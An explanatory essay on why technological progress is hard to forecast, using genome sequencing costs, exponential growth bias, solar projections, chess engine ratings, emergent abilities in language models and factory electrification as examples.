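The FTC was trying to stop Illumina from buying Pacific Biosciences, a maker of long-read machines. The FTC's case summary, *In the Matter of Illumina, Incorporated*, records that the companies abandoned the merger on 2 January 2020, so no court ruled on the allegations. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Illumina’s takeover of PacBio raises competition concerns* provisionally put Illumina's share at about 80 percent of the world market and 90 percent of the British one.

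Some evidence that Illumina held prices up is more direct than its large market share. Core Genomics (2013), a blog about sequencing, reported that the cost had stopped falling earlier that year and then rose when Illumina raised its prices. In NHGRI's figures, the cost rose 17 percent between January and April 2013. The blogger estimated that counting Illumina's 2500 machine made the cost per base look almost 15 percent higher, but believed that the real price was still falling. NHGRI's figures also show a rise in 2012, so a single price increase cannot explain the whole stall.

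Illumina's next machine is better evidence. In January 2014 the company announced the HiSeq X Ten, which it said could sequence a human genome for less than $1,000. Customers had to buy ten machines at once, for $10 million, and agree to use them only on human DNA. Hall (2014) pointed out in *It's only human* that human DNA is chemically the same as banana DNA. Watson (2014) noted in *Illuminating the future of DNA sequencing* that Illumina had itself presented data from a virus sequenced on the machine, so the restriction to human DNA was a licensing condition.

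Hall thought Illumina wanted to match a competitor without cutting prices for everyone else. BGI had bought Complete Genomics, a sequencing service that competed hard on price but handled only human genomes. Watson agreed that having Complete Genomics sequence a human genome cost less than using a laboratory's own Illumina machines. Neither had inside information, but their account explains the odd terms of sale. It also implies that scientists who worked on other species paid more than the technology required.

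The X Ten caused the 2015 drop in cost, from $4,211 in April to $1,363 in July. Wetterstrand and LoTempio say that the chemistry was largely unchanged and that the gain came from running many machines in parallel. The drop appeared in NHGRI's figures about 18 months after Illumina announced the X Ten, so the chart again shows when a technology was adopted rather than when it was announced.

Weak competition cannot be the whole explanation. The FTC alleged that Illumina had held monopoly power since at least 2009, and NHGRI's figure for the cost of a genome fell ninefold in the two years after October 2009. If the FTC was right about the date, costs fell very fast for a while even with a dominant supplier.

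Another reason is that some costs don't fall with the price of reading a base. In *Opinionome*, a set of short opinion pieces from the Broad Institute, Ashlee Earl says that sequencing makes up 70 percent of the cost of a human genome but only 15 percent for a bacterium, whose genome is about 600 times smaller. Preparing a sample takes about the same work for both. If sequencing became free, a human genome would still cost 30 percent of what it did before, and a bacterial one 85 percent.

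These fixed costs could explain much of the slow progress after 2015, but not the beginning of the stall. The Broad Institute's cost breakdown dates from when a human genome cost about $1,300, so the costs outside the sequencing step came to roughly $400. Even if they had been twice as high in 2012, they could not explain why a genome stayed at around $6,000.

Andy Hollinger of the Broad Institute blamed the plateau on the dominance of one manufacturer and one approach, and on computing, because there was little point in sequencing a million genomes if nobody could analyse them in a reasonable time. Hernandez's *An Orthogonal Approach to Genome Sequencing* (2018) also cites experts who said that competition had slowed.

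The technology may have had less room left to improve. MIT Technology Review quoted Illumina's president, Francis de Souza, as doubting that the price could fall another tenfold from $1,000. He wasn't neutral, since he ran the company that set the price, but he has been right so far about Illumina's own machines. Illumina now puts its price at around $200.

Later events favour the competition explanation. Some of Illumina's main patents expired, and in 2022 it settled its patent dispute with BGI, whose subsidiary MGI then began selling machines in the United States. Two American start-ups, Element Biosciences and Ultima Genomics, launched machines the same year. Illumina responded in September 2022 by announcing a model that it said would sequence a genome for $200, compared with about $560 on its best existing machine. The newcomers also brought new designs, so better machines may have lowered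 prices as much as the threat of losing customers did.

### Prices since 2022

NHGRI's figures end at $525 in May 2022, and nobody has continued them on the same basis. Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that anyone will, because laboratories now use several technologies that produce different kinds of data. Most figures for later years are manufacturers' prices, which normally cover only the chemicals for a run on a large machine at full capacity. They leave out the cost of the machine, staff, sample preparation and analysis.

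Front Line Genomics reports that in 2022 Ultima announced it was aiming for a $100 genome. By late 2026 Ultima said the chemicals for one genome cost $60, and Element claimed a $100 genome. *Sequencing Costs*, a personal web page that prices experiments for researchers, lists $3 per billion bases as achievable on most of the best machines in August 2025. At that rate, the 90 billion bases needed for a genome at 30-fold coverage would cost $270, excluding sample preparation. This is well above the manufacturers' lowest figures, but a personal page is weak evidence.

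Ultima's $60 covers only chemicals, while NHGRI's $525 covers full production costs, so comparing them exaggerates the recent fall in cost. It would suggest that the cost has halved every year and a half since 2022, as though a new fast phase had begun. Each company's own figures show much slower rates. Ultima went from $100 to $60 in about four years, a halving time of five to six years, which is about the pace of NHGRI's figures after 2015. (The $100 was only an announcement in 2022, so the price that customers actually paid may have fallen faster.) Element offered $200 a few years before its $100 claim. Illumina says the price was $1,000 in 2015 and is around $200 now, which means that it halved every four to five years.

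With chemicals at $60 to $200, the other costs matter more than ever. If they are still near the $400 implied by Earl's percentages, they exceed the manufacturers' advertised price. Illumina says it has stopped focusing on the cost per billion bases and now aims for the lowest cost from sample to result. This makes sense for customers, and it also suits Illumina because its competitors advertise cheaper chemicals.

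## Steady exponential growth that looks like no progress

Sequencing costs fell suddenly because laboratories switched to a faster method. A technology can also appear to take off while growing at the same exponential rate as before, because the early amounts are tiny compared with the goal.

The number of doublings still to come depends only on the share of the goal already done:

doublings remaining = log₂(1 / share done)

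A project that is 1 percent complete must double 6.6 times to finish, and one that is 0.01 percent complete must double 13.3 times. Multiplying the remaining doublings by the doubling time gives the time left. A project that starts at 0.01 percent and doubles at a steady rate has therefore used three-quarters of its schedule when it reaches 10 percent.

| Share done | Doublings remaining | Time left if it doubles every 12 months | Time left if it doubles every 15 months |
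| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 13.3 | 13.3 years | 16.6 years |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 10.0 years | 12.5 years |
| 1% | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 8.3 years |
| 10% | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 4.2 years |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 year | 1.3 years |

An error in the doubling time throws off early forecasts more than late ones. If the doubling time turns out to be 15 months instead of 12, a forecaster who set a date at 0.01 percent is wrong by 3.3 years, and one who waited until one percent is wrong by 1.7.

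### Why the curve has no knee

If an exponential had a knee, it would presumably be where the line on the chart bends most sharply. The line bends most sharply where it climbs at about 35 degrees, so the position of that bend depends on how the chart is drawn. On a square chart that covers N doublings and runs from zero to the final level, the sharpest bend is at about 1/N of the full height.

If a quantity doubles every year and is plotted on a square chart scaled to fit the data, the curve bends most sharply at year 6.7 of a ten-year chart and at year 15.7 of a twenty-year one. The bend moves because changing the vertical scale of an exponential has the same effect as shifting it sideways. If y = 2ᵗ, then 8y = 2ᵗ⁺³, so stretching the vertical axis eightfold gives the same curve three years earlier.

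To check whether growth has really sped up, it is better to divide each value by the one before. MathBench's *Do ALL curves get "unbent" by taking the log?*, a teaching page from the University of Maryland, does this for the squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. They curve upwards on an ordinary chart, but the factors fall from 4 to 2.25, 1.78 and 1.56, so the squares grow more slowly than an exponential that starts with the same factor. Growth is faster than exponential only if the factors rise.

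### Experiments on exponential growth bias

People underestimate exponential growth even when they can see the numbers. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias. In the best-known experiment, from 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed participants a pollution index for five successive years: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. Some participants predicted by intuition what the index would be five years later, and others estimated when it would reach 25,000 if nobody tried to stop it.

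The index grows about 2.7-fold a year, so the right prediction was above 20,000. Someone who kept adding the latest yearly increase of 93 would have answered 613. *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) reports that in some versions of the task, 90 percent of participants gave less than half of the correct value, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth. Showing the growth as a graph did not help.

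In 2022, Hanjo Hamann pointed out flaws in the experiment. Its numbers do not follow an exact exponential, and pollution need not grow exponentially, so a participant who expected it to level off was not necessarily making a mistake. Teichman and Zamir reply that many later experiments found the same bias. Some of these used compound interest, which is exponential by definition.

Christandl and Fetchenhauer asked people how they had reached their estimates, and about a third had simply multiplied the growth rate by the number of periods. For something that starts at 1 percent and doubles every year, that method gives 8 percent after seven years, but the right answer is 128 percent.

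How well people judge exponential change depends heavily on whether the numbers rise or fall. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, estimated that most people who looked at a rising series of numbers took account of only about a fifth of the exponent. At that rate, they would perceive 2.7-fold annual growth as growth of 22 percent a year. With a graph, they took account of only about 4 percent of the exponent. People also adjusted their answers up or down by a constant factor, which varied widely.

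They then showed 35 students falling series, with 30 seconds for each. This time the typical student took account of more than half of the exponent, and the best quarter were about right. When a series has already fallen from 22,026 to 403, the next answer must lie between 403 and zero, while a rising series has no upper limit. People should therefore find it easier to extrapolate a falling price per watt of solar power than a rising number of watts per dollar, although the trend is the same.

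Frequent updates may make the bias worse. In another study that Teichman and Zamir describe, people made better estimates from the series 3, 20, 148 than from 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148, which covers the same period. The shorter series probably helped because each increase looked more dramatic. Someone who checks a technology every few years could therefore get a better sense of its growth than someone who reads about it every month.

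The bias also appears in household finances. *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, an early paper by Stango and Zinman, reported that people shown loan repayments that implied an annual interest rate of 50 percent typically underestimated the rate by about 30 percentage points. A $1,000 loan at 50 percent, repaid in twelve equal monthly instalments, costs about $291 in interest, which looks like a rate of 29 percent to anyone who forgets that the debt shrinks every month.

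Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found that households with a larger bias borrowed more and saved less, even after accounting for many other household characteristics. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the bias affects decisions outside the laboratory.

People can misjudge exponential growth even after it has happened. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans to estimate the number of COVID-19 cases on each of the previous five days. Their estimates rose in almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 45.7 percent.

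Several obvious remedies for underestimating exponential growth fail. Larger rewards for accuracy made no difference in one study, and in another, people with calculators or pencil and paper did no better than people without them. Knowing about the bias is not enough either. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, more than 80 percent of those who had to estimate case numbers thought other people would guess too low, yet their own estimates were still too low.

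People underestimate exponential growth less when it is presented differently. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) described the same growth to one group as a rate and to another as a doubling time, and the second group showed much less bias. Lammers and his colleagues reduced the bias by having people work through the growth step by step. Logarithmic axes also seem to help. The 122 participants in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* underestimated most on linear charts and were much more accurate on logarithmic ones.

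Almost all of these experiments tested quick guesses by people with no special knowledge of the subject. They help explain why the public dismisses a technology that has reached one percent of its goal. They are weaker evidence about professional forecasters, who have data and computer models, so solar power is a harder test.

### Solar power and the International Energy Agency

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, projects the growth of solar power in its yearly *World Energy Outlook*. Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* reports that Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, found these projections too low every year since 2002.

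Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, explains the pattern in Hoekstra's chart. Each edition of the outlook started from the latest number of yearly installations, which was higher than in the previous edition, and projected that it would stay roughly constant. If the world installs the same amount every year, total capacity grows in a straight line, so the agency was in effect treating exponential growth as linear.

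The errors became very large. In the table below, the figures for the agency's 2010 outlook come from the German broadcaster DW. The 2016 row is a reading by the Energy Watch Group, a long-standing critic of the agency, as reported by the news site RenewEconomy. The other two rows are forecasts by commercial research firms and come from PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts.

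| Projection | What it implied | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IEA, 2010 | Under 10 GW of new solar a year, about 85 GW in total by 2017 | 98.9 GW of new solar in 2017, about 400 GW in total |
| IEA, 2016 | New solar peaks in 2016 | New solar kept growing |
| Wood Mackenzie, 2019 | At most 120 to 125 GW a year until 2024 | About 135 GW in a single year by 2021 |
| BloombergNEF, 2019 | 124 to 157 GW in 2021 | 160 to 209 GW in the firm's own later estimate |

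According to pv magazine's summary, a peer-reviewed study of every outlook from 1993 to 2022 found that the agency had projected total energy demand fairly accurately but greatly underestimated solar. Compounding may explain part of the difference. If something grows 2 percent a year for ten years, a forecaster who ignores compounding will predict a rise of 20 percent instead of 22, which is a small error. At 30 percent a year, the same forecaster will predict that it reaches four times its starting size, when it will reach nearly fourteen times.

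The agency answers this criticism by saying that its scenarios are not forecasts. pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) reports this answer only in a critic's summary: "it's not a forecast and any error you find must be attributed to that".

The answer is partly convincing, because the agency's main scenario in those years worked out what would happen if governments carried out the policies they had already announced, and it could not include subsidies that nobody had yet proposed. But the agency also published more ambitious scenarios, and pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) says that even the most progressive of them vastly underestimated renewable energy. Wood Mackenzie and BloombergNEF did make forecasts, and those were too low as well. The agency said on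 its website that its model was designed to "replicate how energy markets function". A model with that purpose should not be wrong in the same direction for well over a decade.

Still, solar growth has not been perfectly steady. In October 2025, pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reported that the agency expected nearly 600 GW of new solar that year. Compared with 98.9 GW in 2017, that is a doubling about every three years on average. But if the 135 GW in PV Tech's report is for 2020, as seems likely, yearly installations grew by about 11 percent a year from 2017 to 2020 and about 35 percent a year from 2020 to 2025. A forecaster who avoided exponential growth bias and compounded the 2017–2020 growth rate would still have predicted only about 225 GW for 2025.

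Kurzweil made the opposite mistake from the agency and predicted growth that was too fast. His 2009 solar forecast assumed eight doublings in 16 years, but at one doubling every three years they would take 24.

The IEA has become more optimistic about solar. *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (Evans and Viisainen, 2024) reports that in its 2024 outlook the agency expected solar generation to quadruple by 2030 and become the world's largest source of electricity by 2033. But a year later it lowered its forecast for new installations between 2025 and 2030 to about 3,600 GW, with a slight dip from 2026 to 2028 because of slowdowns in China and the United States.

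If the 3,600 GW covers all six calendar years, it averages 600 GW a year, so the forecast is flat again. If it covers only the five years after 2025, the average is 720 GW. Growth at the average pace of 2017 to 2025 would add roughly 6,000 GW in those five years. The agency's record is good reason to suspect its new forecast is too low, but exponential growth must end eventually, and this time the agency has named specific causes.

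### When a steady trend gives a date

Counting doublings predicts a completion date only if the endpoint is known, the measure reflects progress on the whole task, and the growth rate stays constant. The Human Genome Project had a known endpoint, but the percentage sequenced left out most of the work, and growth sped up partway through.

Productivity growth was a poor measure of how close America was to a life without work. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, replying to Kurzweil in *Postscript Re* (2000), recalls that Time magazine predicted in 1966 that by 2000 automation would have freed everyone in America from having to work for a living, and that every citizen would receive a comfortable income in the mail. Productivity did keep rising exponentially, as the magazine had expected, but people went on working. Lanier suggests several reasons, including unequal wealth and a work ethic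 entrenched in law and habit.

Lanier also asks whether Kurzweil picks points that fit the curve he wants. He says a pessimist could conclude from Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and a run of failed Mars missions that space exploration was coming to an end. Annual statistics, such as solar installations, are less prone to this problem than a list of milestones chosen afterwards. But they can't show that a trend will continue, and Lanier's other examples are real trends that lasted only until something interrupted them or they reached a limit.

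Kurzweil's forecast about the brain is a harder case than solar power or the genome. In 2010 he and the biologist and blogger PZ Myers argued over Kurzweil's claim that within two decades people would reverse-engineer the brain well enough to understand its basic principles. Myers had reported the timeframe as one decade, and Kurzweil corrected him. Myers replied in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* that the number made no difference because Kurzweil had given no reason to choose any date.

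Myers's main objection was that Kurzweil had no way to measure how much people knew about the brain, how much they needed to know, or how fast they were learning. Without those measurements, nobody can count the remaining doublings or convert them into years. Myers added that a penny in the bank also grows exponentially but won't become a million dollars in 20 years. To do that, it would have to double 26.6 times, or once every nine months. At 5 percent interest, it would take almost 380 years.

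Kurzweil did address the size of the task, arguing that the brain's design might be much simpler than its number of parts suggests. He pointed out that the genome contains a limited amount of information and that the brain repeats the same modules about ten billion times in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, and about a billion times in the cortex.

Myers replied that the genome only starts a process, and that development adds information. He said you cannot judge how complex a piece of software will be by counting the transistors in the chip that runs it. He agreed that the cortex is repetitive but said that the differences between individual neurons matter and that the genome does not specify them.

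Even if Kurzweil is right about the simplicity of the brain, his argument only addresses how much scientists would need to understand. It does not show how much they already understood in 2010 or how quickly their understanding was growing, and the speed of computers or brain scanners is at best an indirect measure of either. Myers was right that the forecast was not based on a measured trend. But he gave no measurement himself when he wrote that research had only scratched the surface, so his expectation of "a long hard slog" rests on his judgement as a biologist.

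## Steady progress that crosses a threshold

Steady progress can surprise people, just as exponential growth can. If there is a threshold effect, the result people care about can stay almost unchanged for years and then change quickly, even though the underlying progress is even.

A simple example is a task with n steps that must all succeed. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. With 50 steps, raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the chance of finishing from about 0.5 percent to about 60 percent. Someone who tests only the whole task would see this large change but miss the modest improvement in each step that produced it.

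The table shows what happens if the error rate per step halves every year.

| Year | Error rate per step | Success with 1 step | Success with 10 steps | Success with 50 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 5% | 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 97.5% | 78% | 28% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 98.8% | 88% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 99.4% | 94% | 73% |

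Longer tasks become feasible later, but not more abruptly. When the error rate q is small, pⁿ is close to exp(−nq), so the chance of success depends only on the product of length and error rate. Raising that chance from 5 percent to 80 percent takes slightly under four halvings of the error rate, whether the task has 50 steps or 5,000. A task ten times as long reaches the same chance of success 3.3 halvings later.

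The model assumes that nobody can repair a mistake. If a worker notices every failed step and gets one more try at it, an error rate of 10 percent becomes 1 percent, and the success rate on the 50-step task rises from 0.5 percent to 60 percent. The model also assumes that the steps are equally hard. If one step is much harder than the rest, the whole task succeeds about as often as that step does, and progress looks gradual.

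### Chess ratings before and after 1997

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Machines' numerical chess ratings had been rising for decades, but the win seemed sudden to most people.

The usual system, named after its inventor Arpad Elo, turns the gap between two ratings into a prediction. As Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, explains, a player rated D points above an opponent should score

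1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

of the available points, where a win counts as one and a draw as half. A lead of 200 points is worth 76 percent. An average tournament player has a rating of around 1500 and a grandmaster usually 2500 or more. Kasparov stood at 2795 when he lost, according to Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that AI took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman play. It was published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, and is the source for the table's first row and last two rows. The 1988 figure comes from Regan, and the others come from *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (1990), an article by Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, who built Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue.

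| Year | Machine or program | Rating | Points gained per year since the row above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | 800 | |
| 1966 | MacHack-6 | about 1500 | 78 |
| 1979 | Chess 4.x | 2000 | 38 |
| 1983 | Belle | 2200 | 50 |
| 1988 | Hitech | 2400 | 40 |
| 1990 | Deep Thought | 2552 | 76 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 | 22 |
| 2020 | Best program on the Swedish list | 3558 | 47 |

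The first rating is weak evidence because AI Impacts took it from an unsourced chart. The low rate before 2006 is also misleading because the programs ran on different kinds of hardware. Belle, Hitech and Deep Thought used specially built machines, while the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which rated the last two programs, tests on ordinary computers. The association's list starts in 1984 with a program rated 1631, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, and from then until 2006 the best program gained 58 points a year.

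The trend did not change when programs became better than people. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no single jump in the Swedish ratings from 1984 to 2018 worth ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The largest jump, in 2008, was worth four years, and it came when the association introduced faster computers and a much stronger version of Rybka at about the same time.

The formula for expected scores explains much of the surprise. Suppose a machine starts 1,200 points below the champion and gains 40 points a year. After 20 years it is still 400 points behind, and its expected score has risen only from 0.1 percent to 9 percent. After another 15 years it is 200 points ahead, and its expected score is 76 percent.

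Kasparov recalls playing 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg in 1985 and winning every game, which surprised hardly anyone. The best home machines were then rated roughly 1,000 points below him, which gave them an expected total score of about a tenth of a point from 32 games. Another 200 rating points, or several years of progress, would have raised that total to three-tenths of a point, so he would probably still have won 32–0.

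Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov was also narrow. It scored 3.5 points out of 6, up from 2 in 1996, and luck alone can easily produce a difference of 1.5 points over so few games. Regan rated the moves themselves by comparing them with a later program's choices, and put Deep Blue at 2915 in the match it lost and 2850 in the match it won. Each rating has a margin of error of about 200 points, so the drop doesn't mean Deep Blue got worse, but the ratings show no leap either, even though IBM had heavily upgraded the machine.

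A weaker player had already lost to computers in the same way. David Levy, an international master rated 2380, bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. In 1978 he won the deciding match against Chess 4.7, which scored 1.5 out of 6. In 1989 Deep Thought beat him 4–0, a defeat that *ComputerChess History* calls more decisive than most had imagined. At 40 rating points a year, computers would have gained 440 points in those eleven years, enough to raise their expected score against Levy from 25 percent to about 80 percent.

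### Forecasts of the champion's defeat

Forecasters in the 1980s knew roughly what rating a machine needed to beat the world chess champion and how fast machine ratings were rising. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*, an online discussion (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), reports that in 1986 Levy extended the ratings of programs from 1967 to 1985 and arrived at 1994. A cruder calculation gives 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. The best machines gained 41 points a year from 1966 to 1983, and at that rate Belle's successors would have matched Bobby Fischer's record of 2785 in 1997. The exact match is luck, since slightly different data gave Levy a date three years earlier.

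Experts who judged the machines by their play tended to expect a longer wait. In a 1989 survey of 43 computer scientists and strong players at the computer world championship, the average estimate was 2005, excluding those who said never. Levy said 2014. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the program Cray Blitz, said 2000, but by 1993 he had changed his estimate to between 2010 and 2020. He had spent years failing to teach his program when it was worth having an isolated passed pawn, which has no neighbouring pawns to defend it and no enemy pawns in its way.

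Hyatt was right about the weakness, but a program can have glaring weaknesses and still win. *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991) records a conference panel in which Jonathan Schaeffer made a similar argument. He thought existing methods would fail to beat the champion in a match "for a long time to come", because it was easy to set up positions that a computer could not handle, even one a thousand times faster. His colleague Tony Marsland expected the champion to lose a 12-game match to a computer within 25 years.

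Kasparov misjudged when a computer would cross a lower threshold, beating a grandmaster. In January 1988 he said there was "no way" this would happen before 2000, and ten months later Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen. In 1989 he told a columnist that the machine would approach grandmaster level in two or three years. The Spectator called this optimistic after he beat it twice. Yet *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999) reports that Deep Thought had already won a prize for grandmaster-level results over 25 games in 1988. Its two losses to the world champion were weak evidence of whether it could compete with ordinary grandmasters.

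Deep Thought's builders, Hsu and colleagues, were instead too optimistic. They had seen that a program gained about 200 rating points for each extra ply (a move by one side) it looked ahead, and that each extra ply required it to examine about six times as many positions. A machine a thousand times faster could therefore look 3.9 plies further and gain about 770 points. They forecast that it would reach a rating of 3400 and beat the champion "perhaps as soon as 1992".

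The relation they extrapolated had already begun to weaken. Regan describes an earlier experiment that found diminishing returns from searching beyond seven plies. Hans Berliner, who built Hitech, concluded in 1990 that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Deep Blue ended up between the two forecasts.

Which forecast was best depends on what counts as beating the champion. Deep Blue won a game in 1996 and a match in 1997, but ordinary programs did not pass the best human ratings until 2005 or 2006. Levy's line was off by three years for the match and by more than ten for the rating. The experts' average was off by eight years for the match but almost exactly right for the rating. People in the 1993 discussion were already asking whether the question meant a game or a match.

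### What each sequencing price made possible

A falling price also creates thresholds, because a study becomes practical once the price per sample is low enough for its budget to cover all the samples it needs. In the table, the costs per genome come from NHGRI and the studies come from *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*. The middle column shows how many genomes $100 million would buy.

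| Cost per genome | Genomes for $100 million | Studies that became practical around that cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million | 1 | Reference genomes for humans and the most important laboratory animals |
| $10 million | 10 | Genomes of other species, chosen for comparison |
| $10,000 | 10,000 | Searches for the causes of rare inherited diseases, and surveys of tumours |
| $1,000 | 100,000 | Studies of common diseases, and wider use in hospitals |

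Researchers worked out the genetics of rare inherited diseases before common ones because rare diseases require fewer samples. In a rare inherited disease, a single gene variant with a strong effect appears in nearly all the patients and almost none of their healthy relatives. Diabetes or heart disease may involve hundreds of variants with weak effects, which researchers can detect only by comparing very large groups. Two programmes at the National Institutes of Health aim to sequence 300,000 whole genomes between them. At $10,000 per genome, the sequencing would cost $3 billion, about as much as the Human Genome Project, and at $1,000 it would cost $300 million.

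Researchers often didn't wait for sequencing to become affordable. The International HapMap Project, which began in 2002, set out to map common genetic differences between people. It sampled more than 250 people, and sequencing all their genomes might have cost over $2.5 billion. Instead, the project sequenced selected parts of the genome, at somewhat lower quality, to find places where people differ. It then tested a larger group only at those places.

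This worked because neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so researchers who find one can infer which others are probably nearby. Chips built using HapMap's data now test nearly two million variants for about $50 a person. Researchers studying common variants got much of the benefit of whole-genome sequencing years before it became affordable.

The 1000 Genomes Project started in 2008, when sequencing a genome cost $250,000 to $500,000, and it used similar shortcuts. It read some genomes fewer times than usual and in others sequenced only the exome, the small part that codes for proteins, at about a third of the full cost. Sequencing 2,000 of its samples again in full cost about $3 million in 2019, but would have cost $500 million to $1 billion at the 2008 price.

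A low price was not always enough. By 2004 Sanger sequencing could detect large rearrangements of DNA, but surveying them cost too much. The cheaper machines that followed made surveys affordable, but they read fragments too short to show many of the rearrangements. Such surveys are only now becoming practical, with machines that read longer stretches.

Because different studies crossed their thresholds at different times, research as a whole grew smoothly. A search by Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand found 321 new publications on whole-genome sequencing in 2000, 1,040 in 2005, 3,400 in 2010 and 25,400 in 2018. The number doubled about every three years throughout, and growth hardly accelerated after the cost of sequencing fell a thousandfold. Publication counts are a crude measure, though, since a paper on one bacterium counts as much as one on 10,000 patients.

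### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 AI researchers began to argue about whether some sudden improvements in language models were threshold effects of this kind. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One example was arithmetic, where small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 got almost nothing right but accuracy rose abruptly in larger ones.

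Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how the tests were scored. An answer to a sum counts as correct only if every digit is right, so accuracy behaves like pⁿ, where p is the chance of getting each digit right and n is the number of digits. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. They also found that more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, one requiring an exact match and the other the right choice from a list.

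Wei and his colleagues had themselves warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual improvement, so the two sides disagreed less about the arithmetic than about what to call emergent. For someone who wants a correct sum, an answer with one wrong digit is useless, so the jump in accuracy matters even if the model's skill grew smoothly. The smooth measure is more useful for forecasting because it improves before accuracy does.

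Later work found that changing the metric does not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some tests, including school mathematics and multiple-choice exams, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. The pattern remained with continuous scores, which give partial credit. This is still compatible with gradual progress, because the loss fell smoothly, but nobody could have used those scores to see the improvement coming.

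Researchers have had some success predicting the jumps. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it forecast the model's success rate on a set of programming problems from the results of much smaller models. It extrapolated the logarithm of the success rate, which makes sense under the n-step model because log(pⁿ) is n log p. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task, which made the improvement appear earlier. In some cases they could then predict the improvement for models trained with up to four times as much computing power, which gives useful warning but covers only two doublings.

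### Dating a threshold

Forecasters can predict when a technology will cross a threshold only if they know in advance both the threshold's level and the trend leading to it. On a straight-line trend, the time left is the distance to the threshold divided by the rate of progress. A chess program that is 600 rating points below the threshold and gains 40 a year will reach it in 15 years. Setting the threshold 200 points too high adds five years to the forecast, and so does assuming a gain of 30 points a year instead of 40.

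Chess forecasters had reasonable estimates of both the threshold level and the trend, and Levy's line came within three years of the match. Geneticists knew the level, since anyone could work out what a study of 100,000 people would cost at $1,000 per genome, but they didn't know the trend. From September 2001 to October 2007, the cost per genome had halved every 1.6 years on average, which pointed to a $1,000 genome in about 2028, but it arrived in 2019. Language model developers could forecast the loss quite well, but they didn't know what loss a given ability required until some model had reached it.

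## Groundwork, missing complements and the choice to wait

An invention can also yield little for decades because it lacks a complement, which is another technology, skill or way of organising work that it needs in order to be useful. Money spent during those years looks wasted, and some of it is, but some pays for the later speed-up.

The best-known case is the electrification of factories. In the 1980s, economists were puzzled that productivity grew slowly while computers improved rapidly. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) compared computers with the dynamo, or electric generator. His main comparison, quoted in the newsletter *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, was that someone in 1900 was about as far in time from Edison's first lamps and power stations as David's readers were from the first memory chips and microprocessors.

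### Electric motors in American factories

Manufacturers probably began driving machinery with electricity in 1883, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). In 1889, electric motors in American factories had a total capacity of just over 15,000 horsepower, about 0.3 percent of the power that drove factory machinery. The share was still under 5 percent in 1899, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's paper. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that it was just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929.

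The growth rates in this table come from Devine's figures for American manufacturing.

| Period | Output per hour worked, change per year | Output per unit of capital, change per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1879–1899 | +1.9% | −1.8% |
| 1899–1909 | +1.3% | −1.6% |
| 1909–1919 | +1.1% | −1.9% |
| 1919–1929 | +5.6% | +4.3% |
| 1929–1948 | +1.7% | +2.2% |

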